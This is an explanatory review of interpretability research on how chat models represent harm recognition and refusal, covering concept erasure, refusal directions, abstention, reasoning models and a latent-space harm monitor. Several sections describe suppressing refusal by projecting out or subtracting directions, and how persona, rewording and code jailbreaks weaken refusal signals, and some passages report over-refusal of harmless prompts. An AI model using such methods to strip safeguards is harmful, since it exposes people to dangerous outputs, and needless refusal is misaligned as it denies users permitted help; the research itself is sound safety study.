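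*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to erase linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT's final layer, then measured how well the model still predicted words. How easily a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much erasing it affected word prediction. For example, linear probes found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%.

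Any large edit does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each erasure with the same number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94% to 62% after the targeted erasure and to 90% after the random one, which is good evidence that the removed directions mattered. For dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role, accuracy fell to 7% after the targeted erasure and 12% after the random one. The choice of directions hardly mattered there because INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

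Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment with more precise erasers. Their results for dependency labels, where the unedited model scored 94.1%, show how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | Projections | Word accuracy, targeted | Word accuracy, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
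| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. The experiment did give evidence with mean projection and LEACE, but the drop was 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP. These two methods remove the same linear information, so the gap between their results is probably damage that orthogonal projection does to everything else. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that the number of directions INLP removes changes with the coordinates of the activations, so the size of the control is also somewhat arbitrary.

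Comparison with a random subspace can show that the removed directions mattered, but not whether they mattered because of the concept or because of something correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech, but only to 74% for dependency labels. In the later rerun, accuracy after restoring dependency labels was 87% with INLP and about 97% with either of the other methods. This control can slightly overstate recovery, since adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even in an unedited model.

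For harm and refusal, the correlated concept is known in advance, so an experimenter can measure it directly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on completeness, C, which is how thoroughly it changes a probe's reading of the target concept, and selectivity, S, which is how little it changes the reading of another concept. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

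reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its selectivity formula applies the same probe before and after the edit. A completeness score computed that way could count deleting one coordinate of (y, y) as a full success, so the scores can supplement refitting but not replace it.

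### Edits that open an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a less obvious way in which behaviour can mislead. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input and overwrites part of its activations with values from another. Researchers treat a switch in the output to match the second input as evidence that the overwritten part carries the relevant information. The paper shows that a patch along a single direction can produce this switch through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

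Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries information from the input to the output. If x = 1 and we patch in the values from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't change the third number, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch succeeds completely, although the direction combines a number that doesn't affect the output with one that doesn't vary with the input.

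Makelov and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to edits of the form x − v(v·x), which is the projection formula when v has length 1. Projecting the direction (1, 1, 0) out of this network turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0 for every input. The third number still equals x, and a refitted probe would recover it, so the change in behaviour does not show that the edit erased x.

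They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that introduce Mary and John and break off as John hands something to someone. The model should complete them with "Mary". A direction inside one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the two names, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output before patching, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, which would be surprising if the layer carried the information.

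A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Its effect was 141% with the full direction and 128% without the part that the relevant later heads do not use. An effect above 100% means that the model rated the wrong name as more likely on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update at a token position passes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass the edit. This is somewhat reassuring for work on harm and refusal, which mostly edits the residual stream.

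In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Their best argument is that the diagnostic test also fails the third hidden number, which the network uses to produce its output. Removing the part of that number's direction that cannot affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Both points seem right to me as criticisms of the diagnostic, but they don't refute the small network's arithmetic, so a projection can still change the output as if a concept were gone while the concept remains in the layer.

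### What linear tests miss

If a refitted linear probe scores at chance, the two classes have equal or nearly equal means, but they can still differ in other ways. Suppose two activations a and b are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that they always match for harmful prompts and always differ for harmless ones. Both classes then average (0, 0), so a linear probe does no better than chance, but the product ab is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. One more layer can make this information linearly readable again. Two ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, can compute the absolute value of a + b, which is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones.

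*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that information can remain after linear erasure in DINOv2, an image model. When LEACE erased information about an image's background at one layer, a refitted linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe's stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. The model's weights were trainable, so training could adjust them to work around the eraser. That can't happen in a chat model with fixed weights, though such a model may still contain nonlinear traces of a concept from its original training.

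A single nonlinear probe can miss information that remains after an erasure. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks scored at chance on one set of edited representations, while a support vector machine, a different kind of nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore trains several families of probe from scratch on the edited data. On one dataset, the probes scored between 52.9% and 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common class. No finite set of probes can prove that the information is gone, but this is more likely when different kinds of probe all fail to find it.

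Later layers can also rebuild a concept from other token positions. If an edit erases harm only at the template token, attention in the next layer can copy it back from the tokens of the request. Editing every position does not always prevent this. Zhang and colleagues applied LEACE to every token after AION-1's first layer, which lowered the R² of a linear probe for spatial extent from 0.903 to 0. After the next layer's attention step, the R² was 0.909, almost the same as in the unedited model. They had fitted the eraser to the average over tokens, so differences between the tokens could still carry the information.

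The erasure nevertheless had a lasting effect. At the end of the network, a probe for redshift had an R² 0.054 lower than normal, compared with 0.011 lower after a control erasure fitted to shuffled labels. The rebuilt signal therefore did not fully replace the original, even though a probe could read spatial extent about equally well from both.

How much of the erased information later layers recover depends on which layer is edited. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the second half of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points below. Refitting a probe only at the edited layer would not have revealed this difference.

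### A checklist

A claim that an edit has removed harm recognition or refusal from a chat model, and left the other intact, needs at least five checks:

1. Refit the probe on the edited activations, at the edited layer and at later ones, using prompts that played no part in fitting the edit. Include more than one kind of nonlinear probe.
2. Compare the change in behaviour with the change after removing random subspaces of equal size. If the two are similar, the result is no evidence about the concept.
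3. Test both concepts, with refitted probes and with behaviour. An edit that erases harm may take refusal with it.
4. Test unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic. A model that produces nonsense has also stopped refusing.
5. Include mismatched cases, meaning harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Without them the labels for harm and refusal are identical, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

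## How many dimensions refusal occupies

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports the best-known result about refusal. In each of the 13 open chat models studied, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the residual stream strongly affected refusal. Weakening it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, which it called "dangerous and potentially harmful".

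That reply would make sense whether the direction represents harm or refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and say that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. They also describe the paper as an existence proof. It shows that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models, but not that it is the only such direction or that it captures everything the model represents about refusing.

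### One control with several inputs

A small example shows how one direction can control refusal without containing all of it. Suppose a model has three reasons to decline and stores them in three coordinates at right angles: h for harm, k for missing knowledge and q for an ambiguous question. Each is 1 if the reason applies and 0 if it doesn't. A later layer adds them up,

s = h + k + q

and the model declines if s is above 0.5. Refusal depends on one number, so it has a single control axis, which points along (1, 1, 1). But three separate representations feed that number, and increasing any of them makes the model decline. A researcher looking for directions that cause refusal could find h, k, q or any mixture of them, and some of these have a cosine similarity of 0 with each other.

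### Cones and representational independence

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a search for such directions. The researchers looked for orthogonal directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0

affects refusal. These mixtures form a cone. Negative weights are not allowed because one direction could then cancel another. Adding more of any direction in the cone should make refusal steadily more likely, while projecting it out should suppress refusal of harmful prompts and leave behaviour on harmless ones alone. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models seemed to support more dimensions, although the least effective directions got weaker as the cones grew.

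Adding these directions gives weaker evidence that refusal occupies several dimensions than projecting them out does. If a model reads refusal along a single axis w, then adding any direction with a positive dot product with w raises the reading. Five orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w, and every mixture in their cone also raises the reading. But if an activation lies along w, projecting out one of the five directions removes only a fifth of the reading. A single linear readout therefore does not easily explain a cone in which each projection suppresses most refusals, unless a threshold or later layers magnify the small reduction.

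Orthogonal refusal directions can still affect each other through later layers. If a later layer measures the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, r, then removing v also removes what the layer would have added along r.

The same paper therefore defines a stricter condition than orthogonality. Two directions are representationally independent if projecting out either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The researchers found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, but each additional direction added less. Changes to the prompt's text could also weaken one of these directions, so the model uses it even when no one edits its activations.

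This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal, but it is also compatible with a shared control. In the example, h and k are representationally independent because removing one leaves the other unchanged, yet both feed into s. The search also trained all its directions toward the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

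*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. These included responses to hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that it wrongly declines. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly orthogonal. The safety-related directions formed one cluster, and the directions for missing information or abilities formed another.

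Ten of the eleven directions subtract the average of the same set of harmless prompts, so a cosine near 0.5 is not evidence of a shared refusal component here. If a, b and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5 only because both contain −c. Evidence for a shared component has to come from the model's behaviour.

Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The model was then refusing nearly everything, so differences between the directions would have been hard to see. Lower strengths are more informative, and there the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless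 ones. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had practically no effect, leaving the two rates at 50% and 47%.

The directions differed more in how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Projection separated the kinds of refusal better than addition did. Projecting out a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the non-safety kinds. Projecting out a direction computed from all eleven kinds together suppressed refusal much more broadly. The three-coordinate example behaves similarly. A contrast between harmful and ordinary prompts points along h, and removing h leaves refusals due to k and q in place. A contrast that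 pools all three reasons equally points along (1, 1, 1), and removing that direction fixes s at 0.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) show in *What Drives Representation Steering?* how different directions can have the same effect. For each of two small models, they computed refusal vectors in three ways, and the cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector they then identified a circuit, the subset of connections between model components that carries the vector's effect to the output. The circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of the others.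 Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10%. The vectors therefore acted through nearly the same later components, despite pointing in quite different directions.

Some directions influence refusal through another direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B has one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones for features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

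### What the dimension counts measure

Refusal can be described as having one direction or many without contradiction if the two descriptions count different things. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour, beyond which more dimensions add little. For refusals that come from safety training, the steering dimensionality was one in both models they tested. Several distinct directions gave similar control, so more directions were available than were needed.

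The researchers also studied refusal in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to decline every request, including a question about nuclear fission. Five dimensions were not enough to control this refusal reliably. This second result is harder to interpret because the method changed along with the kind of refusal. The researchers computed these directions from refusing and complying responses, not from harmful and harmless prompts. In the smaller model, removing three or more dimensions also started to make the output incoherent.

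*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts how many principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are needed to explain 80% of the variance. The count is substantially higher for harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses than for harmful prompts it refuses. But this variance includes differences in topic and wording, so the higher count may only mean that the harmless prompts are more varied.

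### Refusing from ignorance or ambiguity

Chat models also decline questions because they don't know the answer or can't tell what the user means, which researchers call abstention. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, computed an abstention direction from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises. They then asked a Llama model who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra did). The model replied that there was no record of such a person when they added the abstention direction, and that it couldn't provide information on that when they added a safety refusal direction instead.

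The two directions produced different kinds of reply, but they were not independent. Subtracting the abstention direction made all three main models answer most of the harmful requests they otherwise declined. Removing the abstention direction's overlap with the refusal direction beforehand weakened this effect in two models and barely changed it in Llama.

A shared control is enough to explain the Llama result without a hidden link between the two representations, because subtracting along one reason can cancel another even when the two are orthogonal. In the example, a harmful prompt has coordinates (1, 0, 0). Projecting out k changes nothing, because k is already 0. Subtracting 1 from k gives (1, −1, 0), so s falls to 0 and the model answers.

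Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used more closely matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They paired requests about fictional or unknown things with similar requests about real, sensitive ones, and matched each request with a nearly identical one that the model should answer. Linear probes trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

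Son and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier layers determine that it will refuse and its last layers specify the reason. In their results, the two kinds of refusal did diverge late along the chosen axis, but earlier layers could represent the reason in another form. A model presumably has to represent a name as fictional before it can refuse for that reason.

A third comparison, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, treats ambiguity and missing knowledge separately. The three groups report very different cosines with safety refusal:

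| Study | Reason for abstaining | Cosine with safety refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Unanswerable questions | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity | 0.09 |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in method. Son and colleagues used the same topics and templates for both kinds of refusal and report the layer where the directions agreed most. Itai and colleagues used separate datasets for each reason and compared directions from different layers. In the main model they tested, the behaviours were linked despite the low cosines. Changing the missing-knowledge direction affected safety refusal, and changing the safety direction affected abstention due to missing knowledge. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention due to missing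 knowledge but barely affected safety refusal.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Refusal can therefore depend partly on this text, which the model takes as input as it continues. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. In all four models tested, answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the decision was not complete before the reasoning began. In one model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes.

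Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of the reasoning text from those of the activations in one reasoning model. Steering against refusal changed the outcome for 39% of harmful requests when the original reasoning stayed in place, and for nearly all of them when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. The researchers then gave the new reasoning to the unedited model, which complied 48% of the time, so part of the steering effect came through the text.

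This also explains why steering can look equally effective with and without reasoning. Itai and colleagues found almost the same pattern of effects in Qwen3-4B's thinking and non-thinking modes, but they applied the intervention while the model was writing its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that projecting out a single direction affected refusal less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5% to 30%. A single direction may therefore describe refusal less well in reasoning models, although both papers studied fairly small ones.

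### Suppressing refusal without erasing it

If refusal has one control and several inputs, an edit can disable the control and leave the inputs readable. Projecting (1, 1, 1) out of the three-coordinate example subtracts the average of the three numbers from each of them:

| Request | Before | After | s after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 0 |
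| Unanswerable | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 0 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 0 |

The model now answers everything, but the four kinds of request still have activations at four different points. If the test prompts are only harmful or ordinary, a refitted linear probe can perfectly identify the ones the model would have refused. If the three reasons for refusal are equally common, the formerly refused requests average (0, 0, 0), the same as the ordinary ones, so a linear probe for refusal does no better than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe can still recover the original decision by checking whether the activation is nonzero, and a linear probe can still pick out each reason.

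A low refusal rate after an edit shows that the model no longer acts on the control for refusal, but the model may still represent the concept. A test of erasure needs probes refitted after the edit. It also needs examples of refusals made for different reasons, because a direction computed only from harmful prompts may miss the other kinds.

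## Evidence that harm recognition and refusal are two directions

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed requests with one but not the other. They sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused.

The first two groups, in which the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. The researchers then checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to. If the activations mainly reflect harm, a harmful request that the model answered should be closer to the other harmful requests. If they mainly reflect behaviour, it should be closer to the other answered ones. Both happened, at different token positions:

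| Request | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the template token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

This is better evidence than a low cosine because it includes the mismatched cases, but it shows only which property has the larger effect at each position. Suppose harm moves an activation by a distance a along one axis, and refusal moves it by b along a second axis at right angles. Refused harmful requests then cluster at (a, b) and answered harmless ones at (−a, −b). A harmful request that the model answers is at (a, −b), which is 2b from the first cluster and 2a from the second, so it is closer to the harmful cluster whenever a is even slightly larger than b. The template token could therefore carry almost as much information about harm as about refusal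 and still produce the pattern in the table.

The researchers also scored jailbreak prompts by their position relative to the clusters. Refusal scores were negative overall, but harm scores stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Those jailbreaks seem to weaken the refusal signal without changing how the model classifies the request.

Zhao and colleagues' monitor, Latent Guard, relies on this separation. It classes a request as harmful or harmless according to which cluster the chat model's own activation falls into, so it needs no second model. If it flags the request as harmful, the surrounding software can act, for example by cutting off the reply. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

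### The reply-inversion test

Clusters show what information the activations contain, but not how the model uses that information. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it, tests whether that direction affects the model's behavior. But adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone don't show that the two directions differ.

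Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words. The prompt states what the user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word that usually begins a helpful reply, and a harmless one calls for a word that usually begins a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

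| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer in both cases, as expected if it changes harm recognition. Adding it switched the model's answer to "Certainly", whereas adding another refusal direction should have made "No" more likely. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that the two directions do different things.

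The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. In the cake example the answer stayed at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model's judgement of harm had not changed. But a direction that promotes the word "No" would produce the same answer even if the judgement had changed. The bomb example suggests that the refusal direction does promote "No", because the answer there changed from "Certainly" to "No". The steering more likely overrode the model's judgement than made it class a bomb as harmless. A version with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would test whether the judgement survives the steering.

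One reader of the work objected that the test's "refusal rate" is the share of "No" answers, whereas a model that truly refused would decline to answer at all. If adding the refusal direction produces an ordinary answer, perhaps the direction does not control refusal in the usual sense. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's function. They think it works at a shallow level by prompting words that express refusal, and that the context determines whether those words amount to declining. If the model were not limited to two answers, they expected it to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". They left open whether models represent declining as a concept or only as a set of words.

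I find the reply convincing, but it narrows the claim to say that the experiment separates harm recognition from a tendency to produce refusal words. There may be a more abstract decision to refuse that neither direction captures.

### How the separation varies with depth

*HARC*, published in July 2026, tracked the harm and refusal directions across the layers of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between them peaks near layer 12 of 32 and falls in the late layers, so whether they look like one direction or two in this model depends on the layer measured.

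The pattern does not hold for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions is between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, with no comparable peak in the middle layers and a sharp rise at the end. In a comparison of five model families, the two directions separated most cleanly in Llama and Gemma and were more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. This ranking is weak evidence because it fits poorly with Qwen's low cosines and the comparison used only one selected layer per model.

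The measurement is also a problem, because *HARC* computes both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the token position. Its "refusal direction" is therefore the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the template token, and the cosine measures how much that difference changes direction between the two positions. The direction for any concept might change as much, so a useful control would be to compute the same cosine for something unrelated to safety, such as the language of the prompt.

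The experiments on replies partly answer this concern. The researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two more directions:

harm in the reply = (mean over harmful replies) − (mean over harmless replies)

refusal in the reply = (mean over refusals) − (mean over harmful replies)

In Llama's late layers, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply were aligned with each other, and so were the two refusal directions. But a harm direction from one position was nearly orthogonal to a refusal direction from the other. If the change of position alone caused these low cosines, the matching directions should have had low cosines too. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where the matching directions had cosines of only about 0.3.

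Within the reply, the harm and refusal directions were less separate, with a late-layer cosine of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These numbers understate the connection because the mean over harmful replies appears in both formulas with opposite signs. If the three means were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.5. A positive cosine implies that refusals score higher on the harm direction, on average, than harmful replies do. The harm direction may therefore track something like a dangerous subject, which refusals share with harmful replies.

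With that caveat, the replies show that a model can register harm while writing even if it didn't when reading the prompt. *HARC* compares three kinds of successful jailbreak, which give the model a persona, reword the request or disguise it as code. In Llama, persona prompts kept the harm reading high but lowered the refusal reading, reworded prompts lowered the harm reading but kept the refusal reading high, and code prompts lowered both. Once the model was writing its reply, both readings for persona and reworded prompts resembled those for ordinary harmful replies. Replies to code prompts also differed from harmless ones. Information about harm can be present while the model writes a harmful reply, although these readings don't show that any later layer uses it.

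The reworded prompts had a high refusal reading, yet the model answered them, which fits poorly with the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. One explanation is that the direction, which was fitted to harmful and harmless prompts, still contains much besides refusal. The clean opposition between persona and reworded prompts also did not appear in Qwen, where both had moderate to high readings on both directions.

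### How a harm signal leads to refusal

A stricter comparison derives the refusal direction by comparing the model's refusals with its answers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* did this in August 2026 with Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, and derived the harm axis from harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The two directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer. In a middle layer, the cosine between them within each language ranged from 0.04 to 0.15.

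The harm axis was nearly the same in all six languages tested. In the same middle layer, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English axis and the Indian-language axes, and 0.95 among the Indian-language axes. But the model refused less reliably outside English. The researchers conclude that this gap arises after the model has detected harm. This is probably mostly right, but detection may also contribute, since the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages and probes detected it about seven percentage points less accurately.

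The harm axis strongly affected refusal even though it was almost orthogonal to the refusal direction. When the researchers added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. The refusal direction did not reliably produce refusals, succeeding in at most one of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to conclude much, but the result suggests that the activation change that best describes a refusal may not cause it.

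Adding the harm axis during a single pass through the network made refusal words more likely at first, but the effect faded within about two layers and had vanished by the output. The intervention had to be repeated as the model wrote. This may be specific to reasoning models, since the researchers did not test a model that answers immediately.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of each layer connect harm to refusal. It compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model made from it by further training (post-training).

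To measure harm recognition, they trained linear probes on the attention and MLP outputs that each layer adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores for possible next words and compared two lists:

refusal evidence = log(total weight on refusal words) − log(total weight on compliance words)

The amount of refusal that an attention or MLP output "writes" is the change in refusal evidence when that output is added to the residual stream. If an MLP raises the evidence by 3 for harmful prompts and by 1 for harmless ones, the difference of 2 is specific to harm. If the harmless value were not subtracted, a component that made refusal more likely for every prompt would appear to respond to harm.

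Probes detected harm more accurately from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding the MLP outputs did not. In all 18 chat models, however, the MLPs added more harm-specific refusal signal to the residual stream than attention did, mostly near the end of the network.

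Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two stages were connected. They ran the model on harmless prompts but replaced some of its attention outputs with those from matching harmful prompts. In one Gemma model, this raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 harmless prompts. When they also restored the original outputs of some later MLPs, refusals fell to 16. The harm signal from attention therefore affected refusal mostly through those MLPs.

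On prompts not used to choose the layers, restoring the outputs of the selected later MLPs removed between 27% and 83% of the shift toward or away from refusal in three models. Restoring later attention outputs at the same depth, as a control, removed at most 19% of the shift and made it larger in two models. The pathway is not a precise circuit, since restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also removed much of the shift, and in a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the selected ones removed only 11% to 19% of it.

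Comparing base and chat models suggests that post-training increases refusal writing more consistently than it improves harm recognition. Harm was already readable in the base models, and post-training did not consistently make it more readable. MLP refusal writing increased in all 18 pairs, and the median share of it in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The base and chat models received differently formatted inputs, which could account for some of these changes. When Weng and colleagues retested six pairs with identical inputs, refusal writing still increased, but its distribution across layers varied.

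In reasoning models, harm recognition and refusal also separate in time. In all six models tested, harm could be read from the activations throughout the chain of thought, but the activations strongly promoted refusal words only where the answer began. The refusal measure has the same limitation as the reply-inversion test, because it counts refusal words. A refusal could be determined during the reasoning without making "Sorry" any more likely as the next word.

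Weng and colleagues also qualify the idea that over-refusal happens after the model has correctly classed a request as harmless. On XSTest, the safe prompts that models refused had higher average harm scores than the safe prompts they answered, but lower scores than clearly harmful prompts. This is compatible with the clusters Zhao and colleagues found, since a prompt can move towards the harmful cluster and still be closer to the harmless one. So at least some over-refusals involve a raised harm signal as well as too strong a response to it.

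The harm and refusal scores contain different information. Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a request should include a reminder for the model to be safe, helpful or both. They tested it mainly on cases that the unaided models had got wrong. The average error rate was 38.1% with the harm score alone, 35.0% with the refusal score alone and 30.3% with both. If both scores measured the same signal, combining them should have helped much less.

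### Whether harm is one direction

Harm covers subjects as different as weapons, fraud and racial hatred, although "the harmfulness direction" has so far meant a single axis. In the reply-inversion experiments, the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of harm than the refusal direction did. This makes sense if a model needs to recognize many dangers but can respond to all of them in much the same way.

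Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft. They used the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, and each probe's weights gave one direction. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions span in practice. A singular value decomposition finds the axis that best fits all the directions, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on, with a singular value σ for the strength of each. The effective rank is the smallest K for which

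(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

K was 1 in all but one layer. If the 55 directions had equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, those cosines would have to be about 0.95. At face value, this means the model represents all kinds of harm along nearly the same line.

But a single direction did not contain all the information. When the researchers projected each probe's direction out of the activations and trained a new probe, it was again highly accurate. They suggest that the kinds of harm may have nonlinear representations, but the new probes were linear, so at least some of the remaining information was linear. The early rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) often give the same result. The effective rank counts only the directions that the first set of probes used, which can be far fewer than the dimensions that carry the concept.

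The experiment may also make the directions look more similar than they are. It used only ten prompts for each kind of harm, and all the probes contrasted them with harmless prompts from one dataset, Alpaca. Any general difference between the two datasets, such as the style of the questions, would appear in all 55 directions. Some of the highest-scoring words also suggest this, as "Halifax" and "Fairfield" were among the top ten for both weapons and data theft. On prompts from other datasets, the average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

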